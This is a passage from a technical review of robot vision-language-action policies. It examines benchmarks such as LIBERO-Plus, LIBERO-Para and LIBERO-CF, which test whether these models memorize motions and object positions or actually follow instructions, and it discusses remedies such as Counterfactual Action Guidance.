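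(How the arm's starting pose affects a policy is a related question. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) examines whether it acts as a shortcut for choosing a motion.)

Removing the state also wouldn't stop a policy from replaying a motion it associates with an object. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained policies on pairs of tasks, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back 5 cm, with 16 demonstrations of each task. When they asked π0.5 to rotate the banana, it usually picked the right object but moved it back. Across four such pairs, π0.5 scored 95.8% on familiar combinations and 38.2% on swapped ones. Choosing the right object earned a third of the points by itself.

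The team's own policy, w²VLA, scored 95.1% and 91.7%, even though it is built around a history of the robot's states. It receives the object's location and the name of the skill through separate channels, and training masks its detailed visual features half the time. In one pair of tasks, training without this masking lowered its score on swapped combinations from 94.4% to 58.3%, because the policy again inferred the skill from the object's appearance.

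## LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus: changing the scene after training

The cup and table-height experiments used real arms, so someone had to reset the scene for every trial. In a simulator, software can alter thousands of scenes. In October 2025, two teams did this with LIBERO. They took policies trained on the original demonstrations, changed the test scenes, and measured how far success rates fell.

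Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 in LIBERO-PRO, with 50 episodes per task. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models and then built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks.

### What each benchmark changes

| What changes | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Their color, texture or size | Extra objects, from a set of 416 |
| Positions | Where the objects stand, absolutely and relative to each other | Where the target stands and how it is turned |
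| Instruction | Paraphrases | Added irrelevant context, descriptions in place of object names, or more complex reasoning |
| Goal | A different target or action | Only in a separate experiment |
| Surroundings | Background and lighting | 950 scene textures, new table and floor surfaces, and the light's color, direction, highlights and shadows |
| Camera | – | The fixed camera moves up to twice as far away, circles the scene, or turns by 2 to 10 degrees |
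| Arm's starting pose | – | Joint angles shift by 0.1 to 0.5 (presumably radians, or about 6 to 29 degrees) |
| Image quality | – | Blur, fog and glass distortion |

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus both keep the altered tasks possible. For example, if the instruction asks for the bowl next to the cookie box, LIBERO-Plus may move the bowl but keeps it next to the box.

LIBERO-Plus is harder than a random sample of such changes would be, because Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or most of their baseline models could solve.

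### Replacing, removing and moving the target

Zhou and colleagues looked for memorized motions in the Object suite task of putting salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing altogether, the arm still reached for where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper.

The attempt to grasp something isn't surprising, because every demonstration includes a grasp. The arm's destination is more informative, since it went to the usual place even though no dressing was there. But these were qualitative examples from a single task, so they don't establish how often this happens.

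The team also measured success as the target moved farther from its original position. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded beyond 0.2 units, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4. If the unit is a meter, as is usual in LIBERO's simulator, 0.2 units is 20 cm. In the LIBERO scene file described earlier, the bowl never started more than about 3.5 cm from the center of its square.

An arm that always returned to the old spot would start missing well before 20 cm, because its gripper opens only a few centimeters. The collapse in success at 20 cm therefore suggests that the policy still used the images to correct the arm's motion to some extent. Even so, Zhou and colleagues saw the arm heading for the old location after small shifts.

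With objects moved in the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes, and OpenVLA and π0 in none.

### Which changes hurt most

Fei and colleagues changed one factor at a time. These are success rates for five of their ten models, before they filtered the tasks:

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
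| Camera | 1.1% | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 66.4% |
| Starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 24.8% |
| Instruction | 26.8% | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 63.3% |
| Light | 4.4% | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 73.0% |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 67.7% |
| Image quality | 19.3% | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| Layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 70.3% |

(π0-FAST is a version of π0 that compresses each action sequence into a short series of tokens.)

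Across all ten models, moving the camera lowered success by 62 points on average, and changing the starting pose lowered it by 60. The average loss was 40 points for changes to image quality, 30 each for layout and lighting, 25 for the instruction and 23 for the background.

The camera result is weak evidence of a shortcut. A policy trained with one fixed camera learns which part of the image corresponds to which part of the table. If the camera is one meter from the table and turns by 10 degrees, an object appears about 18 cm from its true position. Even a policy that had learned to find the target by sight would then reach for the wrong place.

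A new starting pose could cause failures partly through the proprioceptive state, as in Zhao and colleagues' table-height tests. The original OpenVLA receives no state and still dropped to 4.1%, so the state can't be the only cause. The new pose also changes the images, and the arm has to follow a path that no demonstration contains.

Changes in combination do more damage than their separate effects suggest. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate in the normal scene, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. If each change removed a fixed fraction of successes independently, then

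$$s_{11}=\frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 59.7% of the time with a moved camera, 77.1% with a new layout, and 97.1% with neither, so the formula predicts about 47% with both. Fei and colleagues ran an equivalent test with 2,000 trials for each pair of changes, and success with both changes was consistently lower than independence predicts. Scores for single changes therefore overstate how reliable a policy would be in a room where several things differ at once.

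### What the wrist camera contributes

The camera changes in LIBERO-Plus affect only the fixed camera, so a policy can still use its wrist camera. With moved cameras, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7%, while a version trained without the wrist view scored 16.8%. OpenVLA-OFT also did better than the version without the wrist view when image quality was poor or the lighting changed. It did somewhat worse when the arm started in a new pose, perhaps because moving the arm also moves the wrist camera.

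Fei and colleagues tested the wrist camera's role more directly by replacing images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when they blacked out both cameras, but three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes when they blacked out only the fixed camera. They conclude that the close-up wrist view explains why lighting changes harm these models so little.

The test doesn't show that the policies find the target by sight. In LIBERO the target always starts near its usual place, so a policy could move the arm there with a memorized motion and use the wrist camera only for the last few centimeters. The failure with both cameras black doesn't rule out memorized motions either, because a policy that uses images to select a stored path, as He and colleagues proposed, would also fail without them.

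A wrist camera isn't enough to make a policy robust. π0 also receives images from several cameras, yet its success rate dropped to 15.8% when a camera was moved. π0-FAST still succeeded 66.4% of the time, although it scored lower than π0 in the normal scene.

### Extra objects, moved targets and new colors

The layout scores combine tests that add extra objects with tests that move the target. Fei and colleagues found that for five of their models, including π0 and π0-FAST, extra objects lowered success only slightly, while moving the target lowered it much more. They infer that these models can ignore distractors but have learned where the target stands instead of what it is.

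Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, found something similar in newer models when they added one, three or five distractor objects to the scene. Seven models kept an average of 78% of their normal success rate, the smallest drop from any of the 22 changes. LIBERO's training scenes usually contain several objects, which may help. Vo and colleagues' policies did far worse in clutter after training on scenes with a single item.

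The results of changing an object's color or texture are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues found that models' performance sometimes stayed stable when the objects' appearance changed, but attribute most of this stability to overfitting. A policy that recognizes a bowl by its shape will still pick it up after someone paints it red, and so will a policy that reaches for the bowl's usual place without recognizing it. To distinguish the two, researchers need to change the appearance and the position together.

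Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LIBERO-X*, do this in a benchmark whose five levels add one kind of change after another. It comes with a training set of 2,520 new human-steered demonstrations, covering 600 tasks. Five models trained on this set had these average success rates:

| Level | What it adds | Average success | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in position | 39.4% | 65.2% |
| 2 | Larger shifts in position | 29.6% | 53.2% |
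| 3 | Swapped positions and extra objects | 17.0% | 36.0% |
| 4 | New colors, textures, sizes and types of object | 11.5% | 24.1% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 8.2% | 18.0% |

Level 4 removed about a third of the remaining successes, so appearance mattered once the usual positions were no longer reliable. But Level 4 also includes unfamiliar objects, and π0.5 succeeded in 7.2% of tests with those, compared with 28.9% of tests with familiar objects that had lookalikes nearby. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a new color or texture.

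### Rewritten instructions

A language model rewrote the instructions for LIBERO-Plus, sometimes oddly, as when a plate became "the flat surface used for holding food". Success still fell by only 25 points on average, and by 16 for OpenVLA-OFT. Fei and colleagues concluded from this, and from tests with blank and replaced instructions, that the models make little use of language.

In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much greater sensitivity to rewording. They wrote 4,092 paraphrases of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions and changed nothing else. Success rates fell by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points across seven model configurations. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.9% to 64.7%, and π0.5 from 97.6% to 71.4%.

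Renaming objects lowered success the most. Replacing "stove" with "range", for example, preserves the meaning but removes a word the policy was trained on. Depending on the model, success was 20 to 51 percentage points lower when the paraphrase renamed the object than when it kept the name. Indirect requests also lowered average success, from 82.7% with the original action wording to about 48% with questions and hints.

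To find out how the policies failed, Kim and colleagues compared each failed path with the average successful path for the same task. They counted a failed path as different if it was farther from that average than any successful path. Between 80% and 96% of failures were different by this measure, so the paraphrases mostly seem to have made the arm follow the wrong path. Some of these failures may instead be missed grasps, because an arm that misses an object can wander for the rest of the episode.

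These results are compatible because the instruction matters more in some of the four LIBERO suites than in others. LIBERO-Para uses only the Goal suite, where the scene gives no clue to the task. LIBERO-Plus averages over all four suites, including some where the scene reveals the task. If rewording the instructions lowered a policy's score by 40 points on Goal and had no effect elsewhere, the LIBERO-Plus average would fall by only about 11 points, because Goal supplies 410 of the 1,537 tasks with reworded instructions.

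*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* supports this explanation. Giving OpenVLA-OFT the wrong task's instruction removed only 2% of its success on Object but all of its success on Goal. Paraphrases had a clear effect on OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on Goal, where they lowered success by 10 and 7 points, respectively. The original OpenVLA needed the instruction in every suite, and paraphrases lowered its success by 16 to 38 points. The paraphrases kept every reference to an object, which may be why OpenVLA-OFT lost much less on Goal than the 33 points it lost in LIBERO-Para.

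Even where a policy needs the instruction, it may depend on the wording more than the meaning. If it treats the training sentences only as labels for motions, it can retrieve the wrong motion when given a paraphrase. For the original OpenVLA, a paraphrase did less harm the more its wording resembled the training sentence, while a person's judgment of whether the two meant the same thing didn't predict the harm. Similarity of wording predicted the harm only weakly for OpenVLA-OFT and not at all for π0.5, so the label explanation fits the original OpenVLA best.

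OpenVLA-OFT was extremely sensitive to wording in LIBERO-MOR. Chen and colleagues kept the original instruction and added one to three distracting clauses. OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to about 2 in 600 episodes across all four suites, and a single added clause was enough to cause the drop. Yet in *Paraphrase Consensus*, the same kind of model succeeded 96% of the time on Object when given the wrong object's name. The unfamiliar text probably disrupted the policy's actions even though the policy didn't use its meaning. LIBERO-Plus also adds irrelevant context, but OpenVLA-OFT coped with most of its rewritten instructions, so the exact format of the added clauses may matter a great deal.

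The choice of language test also affects how models compare. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six recent models on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para. The models averaged 84% on LIBERO-Plus's rewritten instructions and 71% on LIBERO-Para. Cosmos Policy ranked second on the LIBERO-Plus instructions and fifth on LIBERO-Para.

### Training on changed scenes

Fei and colleagues also tried to close the gap with more varied training data. They replayed LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded, which gave them over 20,000 demonstrations. They then used these to fine-tune a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had trained on all four suites. The table compares the fine-tuned model with two newer models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026. All the scores come from the finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark.

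| Change | OpenVLA-OFT, before | OpenVLA-OFT, after | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| Starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 75.1% | 38.4% |
| Instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 83.9% |
| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 95.8% | 93.7% |
| Image quality | 78.6% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 86.5% | 74.9% |

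The extra training raised OpenVLA-OFT's total from 67.9% to 79.5%, and the gain was by far the largest for moved cameras. The training and test cameras differed by 5 degrees, so the test views were new but close to those seen in training.

Success with new starting poses remained low at 30.3%. The training data included neither new starting poses nor moved targets. Replaying a recorded motion works when the wall changes color or the camera moves, because the correct motion stays the same. When the target moves, the recorded motion goes to the wrong place, so a new one is needed. Training data made by replay therefore leaves out the change most relevant to memorized positions. The layout score still rose by 9 points, perhaps because the new data included extra objects.

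Wang and colleagues, who created LIBERO-X, argue that reused motions are a serious limitation. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 0.9% of the easiest LIBERO-X tests when fine-tuned on the LIBERO-Plus data and 29.0% when trained on the LIBERO-X demonstrations. The team attributes the difference to the variety of motions in the LIBERO-X data. But the LIBERO-X training tasks also closely resemble the test tasks, and the model fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus had never trained on those LIBERO-X tasks, so the higher success rate could come from varied motions, familiar tasks or both.

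*Paraphrase Consensus* provides a better-controlled test for instructions. It trained the original OpenVLA for another 2,000 steps on the same Spatial demonstrations, replacing the ten original instructions with 210 paraphrases. A control model received the same extra training with the original instructions.

| OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial | Original instruction | Trained paraphrases | New paraphrases |
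|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Extra training, original sentences | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Extra training, paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

Training on the paraphrases took about an hour and almost eliminated the loss. The policy still needed the correct instruction for 97% of its success, so it hadn't become robust by ignoring language. On Goal, the same training reduced the loss from 37 points to 4. But each model still had only ten tasks to distinguish, so it could have learned to match more sentences to each stored motion without learning to find a named object in a new place.

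### Scores in late 2026

π0.5 averages 85.3% on the six LIBERO-Plus changes other than language. It does well even with new starting poses, which defeated π0 in 2025. Its training data is more diverse than π0's, which may explain some of the improvement. GR00T N1.7 still succeeds in only 38.4% of those tests, although it scores slightly higher than π0.5 on the ordinary LIBERO tasks.

Standard LIBERO scores are now almost useless for predicting robustness. The six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* scored within 1.6 points of each other on the original tasks, but their averages on the six altered conditions ranged from 70.7% to 85.3%. The two rankings were slightly negatively correlated, though six models are too few to establish a trend.

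Changing how a policy represents its actions may also help. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that expresses motions in a local coordinate system derived from its observations, instead of one fixed to the world. It scored 69.7% with moved cameras, 66.0% with new starting poses and 82.1% with new layouts. It improved on earlier methods most with moved cameras and new starting poses, where the relation between image and motion changes most.

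Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. LIBERO-Gen, from *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, separates tests within the training distribution from tests on new combinations and new domains. The best model tested, π0.5, scored only 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations.

In LIBERO-MOR, from November 2026, seven models succeeded in 79% to 97% of ordinary episodes and 40% to 63% of altered ones. π0.5 again did best, falling from 97.0% to 62.7%. Covering 10% to 40% of the image reduced success the most, followed by errors in the reported gripper pose. Motion blur and delayed commands also reduced the models' normal success rates by more than half on average. These scores measure reliability more than reliance on shortcuts, because any controller would have trouble with a partly blocked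 view or delayed commands, however well it had learned the task.

### Memorized motions or unfamiliar scenes?

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the falling scores that the models mostly recall what they trained on. The scores may instead have fallen because the changes took the models outside their training range. Tsagkas and colleagues explain their own policy's difficulty with new layouts this way, saying that its action expert has limited ability to adapt its motions to placements outside the training distribution.

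As in the crossed tests, a lower success rate doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. A policy that reaches for a cup's old spot and one that heads for the cup but knocks it over both score zero. Zhou and colleagues' test of combined tasks has the same problem. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when given a single instruction to do both. It would fail if it had memorized two complete motions, but it would also fail if its training episodes had ended after one of those steps.

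For cameras and instructions, the retraining results favor the rival explanation. OpenVLA-OFT reached 92.8% with moved cameras after training on varied views, even though the new data contained no new arm motions. The original OpenVLA handled new paraphrases after training on other paraphrases. In both cases, adding the variety missing from the original training data largely solved the problem.

When the target has been moved, the arm's destination is better evidence of memorization than the score. A policy that had memorized the target's location would reach for the empty place where the dressing used to stand, and that movement is hard to explain as a clumsy attempt to reach a visible object. But the policy might still locate objects by sight in familiar scenes and fall back on a learned motion only when the scene looks wrong. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a policy produced a demonstrated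 path even when its camera image was replaced by a picture of a cat or a dog.

Swapping two objects is a more specific test, because the positions stay familiar and only the object in each one changes. Level 3 of LIBERO-X includes such swaps and caused the largest drop of any level, from 29.6% to 17.0%. This suggests that the policies memorized which object goes with which place, but the level also adds irrelevant objects and keeps the larger position shifts from level 2, so the swaps may account for only part of the drop.

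The two explanations overlap. LIBERO's demonstrations vary each object's position by only a few centimeters, so a policy can fit them without learning to find objects elsewhere on the table. Its usable range may therefore be so narrow because it memorized the location. The range also depends heavily on the test. π0.5 scores 86.5% on LIBERO-Plus layouts, which include extra objects as well as moved targets, but only 38% when LIBERO-PRO moves the objects in the Goal suite.

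## Removing or changing the instruction in a familiar scene

When a policy fails after someone moves the target or the camera, the unfamiliar images may be the cause. Several teams have ruled out that cause by keeping the LIBERO scenes as they were in training and changing only the instruction. They deleted it, replaced it with nonsense, or asked for a different object on the same table.

### Blank instructions

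Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave three models an empty instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of LIBERO episodes on average, π0.5 in 51.7% and π0 in 18.5%. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran the same test on five models, including X-VLA, which has about a billion parameters. The table shows success rates with the correct instruction, then with a blank one. The first three rows are from Fang and colleagues, and the other five are from Grant and colleagues.

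| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98 → 83% | 98 → 98% | 98 → 10% | 95 → 85% |
| π0.5 | 99 → 68% | 98 → 57% | 98 → 10% | 92 → 72% |
| π0 | 97 → 28% | 99 → 27% | 96 → 3% | 85 → 16% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92 → 58% | 100 → 96% | 98 → 12% | – |
| π0.5 | 91 → 55% | 91 → 32% | 93 → 6% | 86 → 57% |
| X-VLA | 98 → 48% | 100 → 60% | 94 → 10% | 88 → 28% |
| GR00T N1.5 | – | 93 → 70% | 97 → 0% | 83 → 67% |
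| SmolVLA | – | 89 → 0% | – | – |

No model did better than 12% on Goal, where the scene gives no clue to the task. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on LIBERO without instructions to measure how much the scenes reveal about the task in the other suites. This model succeeded in 90.2% of episodes on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, close to the results of the same model trained with instructions. On Goal it succeeded in 9.8%, compared with 97.4% when trained with instructions.

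π0's low scores therefore don't show that it understands instructions better than the others. The images alone are enough for 99.6% success on Object, yet π0 drops to 27% there without text. It has come to depend on receiving some text, perhaps only as a label. A blank instruction is also an unfamiliar input that could disrupt a policy's movements. SmolVLA is an extreme case. It failed all 500 Object episodes with a blank instruction, and all 12 in another test with empty, one-word or irrelevant text. But a SmolVLA policy trained on MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, succeeded on easy tasks 82% of the time with a blank instruction and 85% with the correct one.

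The two teams' figures for the same model also differ by up to 25 points. Grant and colleagues started all 50 episodes of each π0.5 task from one fixed arrangement, so their 500 episodes per suite cover only ten starting scenes. They measured 32% for π0.5 on Object, but 22% in a smaller batch.

Fei and colleagues, by contrast, report that blank instructions made OpenVLA-OFT much worse only on Long, which they attribute to longer tasks needing more guidance. They used versions of the model trained on each suite separately, whereas Fang and colleagues used one trained on all four together. That could explain a difference on Long, but not good performance on Goal, where even a policy trained on that suite alone would have to guess the task. Since two other teams measured 10% and 12% on Goal, Fei and colleagues' account of that suite is probably wrong, or their test somehow revealed the task.

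### Nonsense, prohibitions and other targets

Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with strings such as "xxx" and "fdsgfdsgsd", and the arm followed nearly the same path as before. This is a single example without success rates, and it comes from the Object suite, where a policy hardly needs the instruction.

Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do its task. It did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes, compared with 26 of 30 when given the normal instruction. The demonstrations included no prohibitions, and "do not pick up the soup" still contains the whole familiar instruction, so a policy that matches wording would also do the task.

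The models evidently encode the instruction even when it barely affects the arm's movements. For every model that takes instructions, Grant and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier that identified the type of prompt (correct, blank, negated and so on) from late-layer activations with over 99% accuracy.

Asking for another object is more informative than deleting the instruction, because the policy still receives a normal sentence. Fei and colleagues tested this in the Object suite, for example by asking for tomato sauce in the scene where the robot had always picked up alphabet soup. Success at the new task fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the recordings they examined, the arm carried out the old task. It took the soup when asked for butter in the soup scene, and took the butter when asked for tomato sauce in the scene where butter was the usual target.

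This is a crossed test. The model had learned to pick up butter in another scene, so unfamiliarity with the word or the object can't explain its failure in the butter example.

Naming the wrong object can still have some effect. When Grant and colleagues did this, GR00T N1.5 completed the original Object task in 50% of episodes, compared with 70% for a blank instruction. The arm may sometimes have reached for the named object, or the conflicting text may only have disrupted its movements. The success rate on the original task isn't enough to tell which happened.

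### LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark that can. LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual") keeps LIBERO's scene layouts and assigns new tasks that the robot could physically do there. It has 50 tasks in four suites, and the team ran 50 trials of each:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only part of the background in training.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the usual one.
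- CF-Long (10 tasks) gives instructions with several steps and new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) asks for objects that didn't appear in the fine-tuning data.

The benchmark records whether the gripper touches the object, which gives a grounding rate, and whether the robot completes the task. It records both twice. The "faithful" score refers to the task in the instruction, and the "biased" score to the task that the robot learned in that scene. The two grounding rates can add up to more than 100%, because the gripper may touch both objects in one episode. These are averages over the four suites:

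| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Touched the usual object | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

The biased scores rule out general clumsiness as the main explanation. OpenVLA-OFT completed almost none of the requested tasks, but it completed the scene's usual task in more than three quarters of the same episodes.

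The models did worst on CF-Object, where none touched the requested object in more than 11.4% of trials. On CF-Long, however, X-VLA completed the requested task in 47.6% of trials and did the usual one in only 9.1%. On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials, while the newer π0.5 did so in only 39.3%.

LIBERO-CF also suggests that testing with blank instructions underestimates how much some models rely on the scene. On Long, π0 completed the usual task in 15.6% of episodes with no instruction. On CF-Long, where the instruction was for a different task, it still completed the usual one in 63.1%. The two sets of tasks aren't exactly matched, but the gap is large. π0 seems to need some instruction to move competently, though an instruction for the wrong task is often enough.

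To find out whether the usual object was drawing the arm away, Fang and colleagues removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions:

| Model | Completed the requested task, usual object present | Usual object removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Average | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The average grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. π0.5's success more than doubled, which seems too large a gain to explain by the removal of an object leaving fewer things for the gripper to touch by accident. So in many of the original failures, the policy could do the requested task but did the usual one instead. A map of π0.5's grasps over 50 trials fits this. With a new instruction, the grasps clustered around both the requested object and the usual one, and with no instruction, most were at the usual one.

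### What the scene suggests and what the instruction adds

Both Fang and colleagues and Lian and colleagues use Bayes' rule to separate the influence of the scene from that of the instruction. Let $o$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. There are two ways to write the probability that $a$ and $\ell$ occur together in scene $o$:

$$P(a,\ell\mid o)=P(a\mid o,\ell)\,P(\ell\mid o)=P(\ell\mid a,o)\,P(a\mid o).$$

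Dividing by $P(\ell\mid o)$ gives the policy:

$$P(a\mid o,\ell)=P(a\mid o)\cdot\frac{P(\ell\mid a,o)}{P(\ell\mid o)}.$$

The factor $P(a\mid o)$ is a vision-only prior over what the robot usually does in this scene. The fraction is the language term, which is greater than 1 for actions that make the instruction more likely and less than 1 for actions that make it less likely.

Suppose the robot picked up soup in 95% of the demonstrations in some scene and tomato sauce in the other 5%. Someone now asks for the sauce, and the policy has learned a noisy link between words and actions that gives this sentence a probability of 0.8 if the arm reaches for the sauce and 0.1 if it reaches for the soup:

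| Action | Prior | Probability of the sentence | Product | After normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the soup | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 70% |
| Reach for the sauce | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 30% |

The language term favors the sauce 8 to 1, but the prior favors the soup 19 to 1, so the arm usually goes to the soup.

In most LIBERO scenes the imbalance is complete, because the robot only ever did one task there. Lian and colleagues express this with mutual information. Given the scene, the information that the action and the instruction share is

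$$I(\ell;a\mid o)=H(\ell\mid o)-H(\ell\mid a,o)\le H(\ell\mid o),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the remaining uncertainty. If the scene determines the instruction, $H(\ell\mid o)=0$ and the shared information is zero too. In Goal, ten equally common instructions leave $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits of uncertainty, which only the text can resolve.

When the scene already determines the instruction, imitation data doesn't constrain how the policy responds to a new combination of scene and sentence, just as it doesn't constrain the bowl's weight in the cup-and-bowl example. Pretraining, or fine-tuning on other scenes, can still make the policy more likely to follow the instruction, which may be why π0 found the requested object in most CF-Spatial trials. Lian and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary imitation learning can't teach a policy to use the instruction in such scenes is therefore slightly too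 strong.

### Counterfactual Action Guidance

If the prior overwhelms the language term, one remedy is to amplify the language term while the robot is running. Fang and colleagues do this with Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG). It computes one chunk of actions with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. The difference between them is an estimate of the instruction's effect, which CAG scales by a factor $\omega$:

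$$a_{\text{CAG}}=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

With $\omega=1$ this is the original policy, and with $\omega=0$ the instruction has no effect.

Suppose the soup is on the left and the sauce is on the right. Without an instruction, the policy would move the gripper 8 cm to the left (−8). When asked for the sauce, it still moves the gripper 2 cm to the left (−2). The instruction's effect is therefore $-2-(-8)=6$ cm to the right. Multiplying this effect by $\omega=1.5$ moves the gripper $-8+1.5\times6=1$ cm to the right, and $\omega=3$ moves it 10 cm to the right.

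The same arithmetic can make the gripper overshoot. If the original policy already moved it the correct 6 cm to the right, $\omega=3$ would move it 34 cm to the right. Fang and colleagues found that high values of $\omega$ made the robot less precise. They chose the best value for each model by experiment, using 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT and 1.5 for the others.

CAG resembles Wu and colleagues' PCD, but it hides the instruction instead of the target. It has a similar weakness: if the instruction doesn't change the policy's action, there is nothing to amplify. (Amplifying the instruction can also backfire when the policy uses it to recall an old location.)

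There are two ways to get the vision-only actions. The training-free version runs the same policy with a blank instruction. The other version trains a second policy without instructions, so that a blank input is normal for it. Each cell below gives the LIBERO-CF average without CAG, then with the training-free version, then with the second policy:

| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the usual task |
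|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 → 5.8 → 11.3% | 0.4 → 0.9 → 2.1% | 78.6 → 76.3 → 41.0% |
| π0 | 28.8 → 31.9 → 37.3% | 9.6 → 9.6 → 10.4% | 45.0 → 27.6 → 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 30.8 → 40.5 → 46.3% | 13.2 → 16.8 → 21.7% | 60.9 → 43.5 → 36.2% |
| X-VLA | 37.3 → 39.7 → 41.0% | 13.8 → 19.5 → 17.1% | 39.3 → 42.6 → 31.1% |

CAG is better at stopping the usual task than at producing the requested one. With a second policy, OpenVLA-OFT completed the usual task 38 points less often but the requested task only 2 points more often, so in most of the affected episodes it must have completed neither. π0.5 benefited more, with a drop of 25 points and a gain of 8.5. Fang and colleagues point out that guidance can't supply a skill the policy lacks.

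To avoid needing the second policy, they also trained a single π0.5 with the instruction randomly removed from some examples, as is standard for guidance in image generators. Success on the requested CF-Spatial tasks fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, and the robot did the usual task in 86.5% of trials, up from 56.9%. Randomly hiding an input trains a policy to work without it. That helped when the hidden input was the proprioceptive state, but the policy already makes too little use of the instruction.

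Fang and colleagues then tested CAG on a real Franka arm. In most scenes, they trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task and a single demonstration of each of two alternatives. CAG with a second policy raised average success by 17.2 points, but the gain varied by task. When asked for a mustard bottle, π0.5 went to it in 6 of 10 trials without CAG and in all 10 with CAG. When asked for the left of three identical cups after training mostly on the middle one, it took the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials without CAG and in 7 of 10 with CAG.

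A policy could also continue through a learned sequence when the instruction covered only part of it. After learning to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, π0.5 often went on to the banana even when the instruction mentioned only the apple. CAG made this less frequent.

A few more demonstrations can do as much as CAG. For four of the alternative tasks, the team varied how many demonstrations of each alternative the policy received. Added up, the successes in 40 trials were:

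| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with CAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

Using two demonstrations instead of one raised π0.5's successes from 8 to 22, slightly more than adding CAG did. Combining the two remedies also worked well. CAG can be applied to any instruction, whereas adding demonstrations requires someone to anticipate the alternative tasks. But CAG's second policy roughly doubled memory use, from 8.5 to 16.5 GB, and increased the time per chunk from 80 to 133 milliseconds.

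### LangForce

Lian and colleagues instead change how the policy is trained, so it runs at its normal speed afterwards. They first ran three pilot experiments, and in each they trained a policy without instructions. The LIBERO results above come from one of these experiments.

Another experiment used RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks. Across 24 tabletop tasks, the policy succeeded 44.6% of the time without instructions, compared with 47.8% for the ordinary version. With 50 trials per task, this gap of about 3 points could be due to chance.

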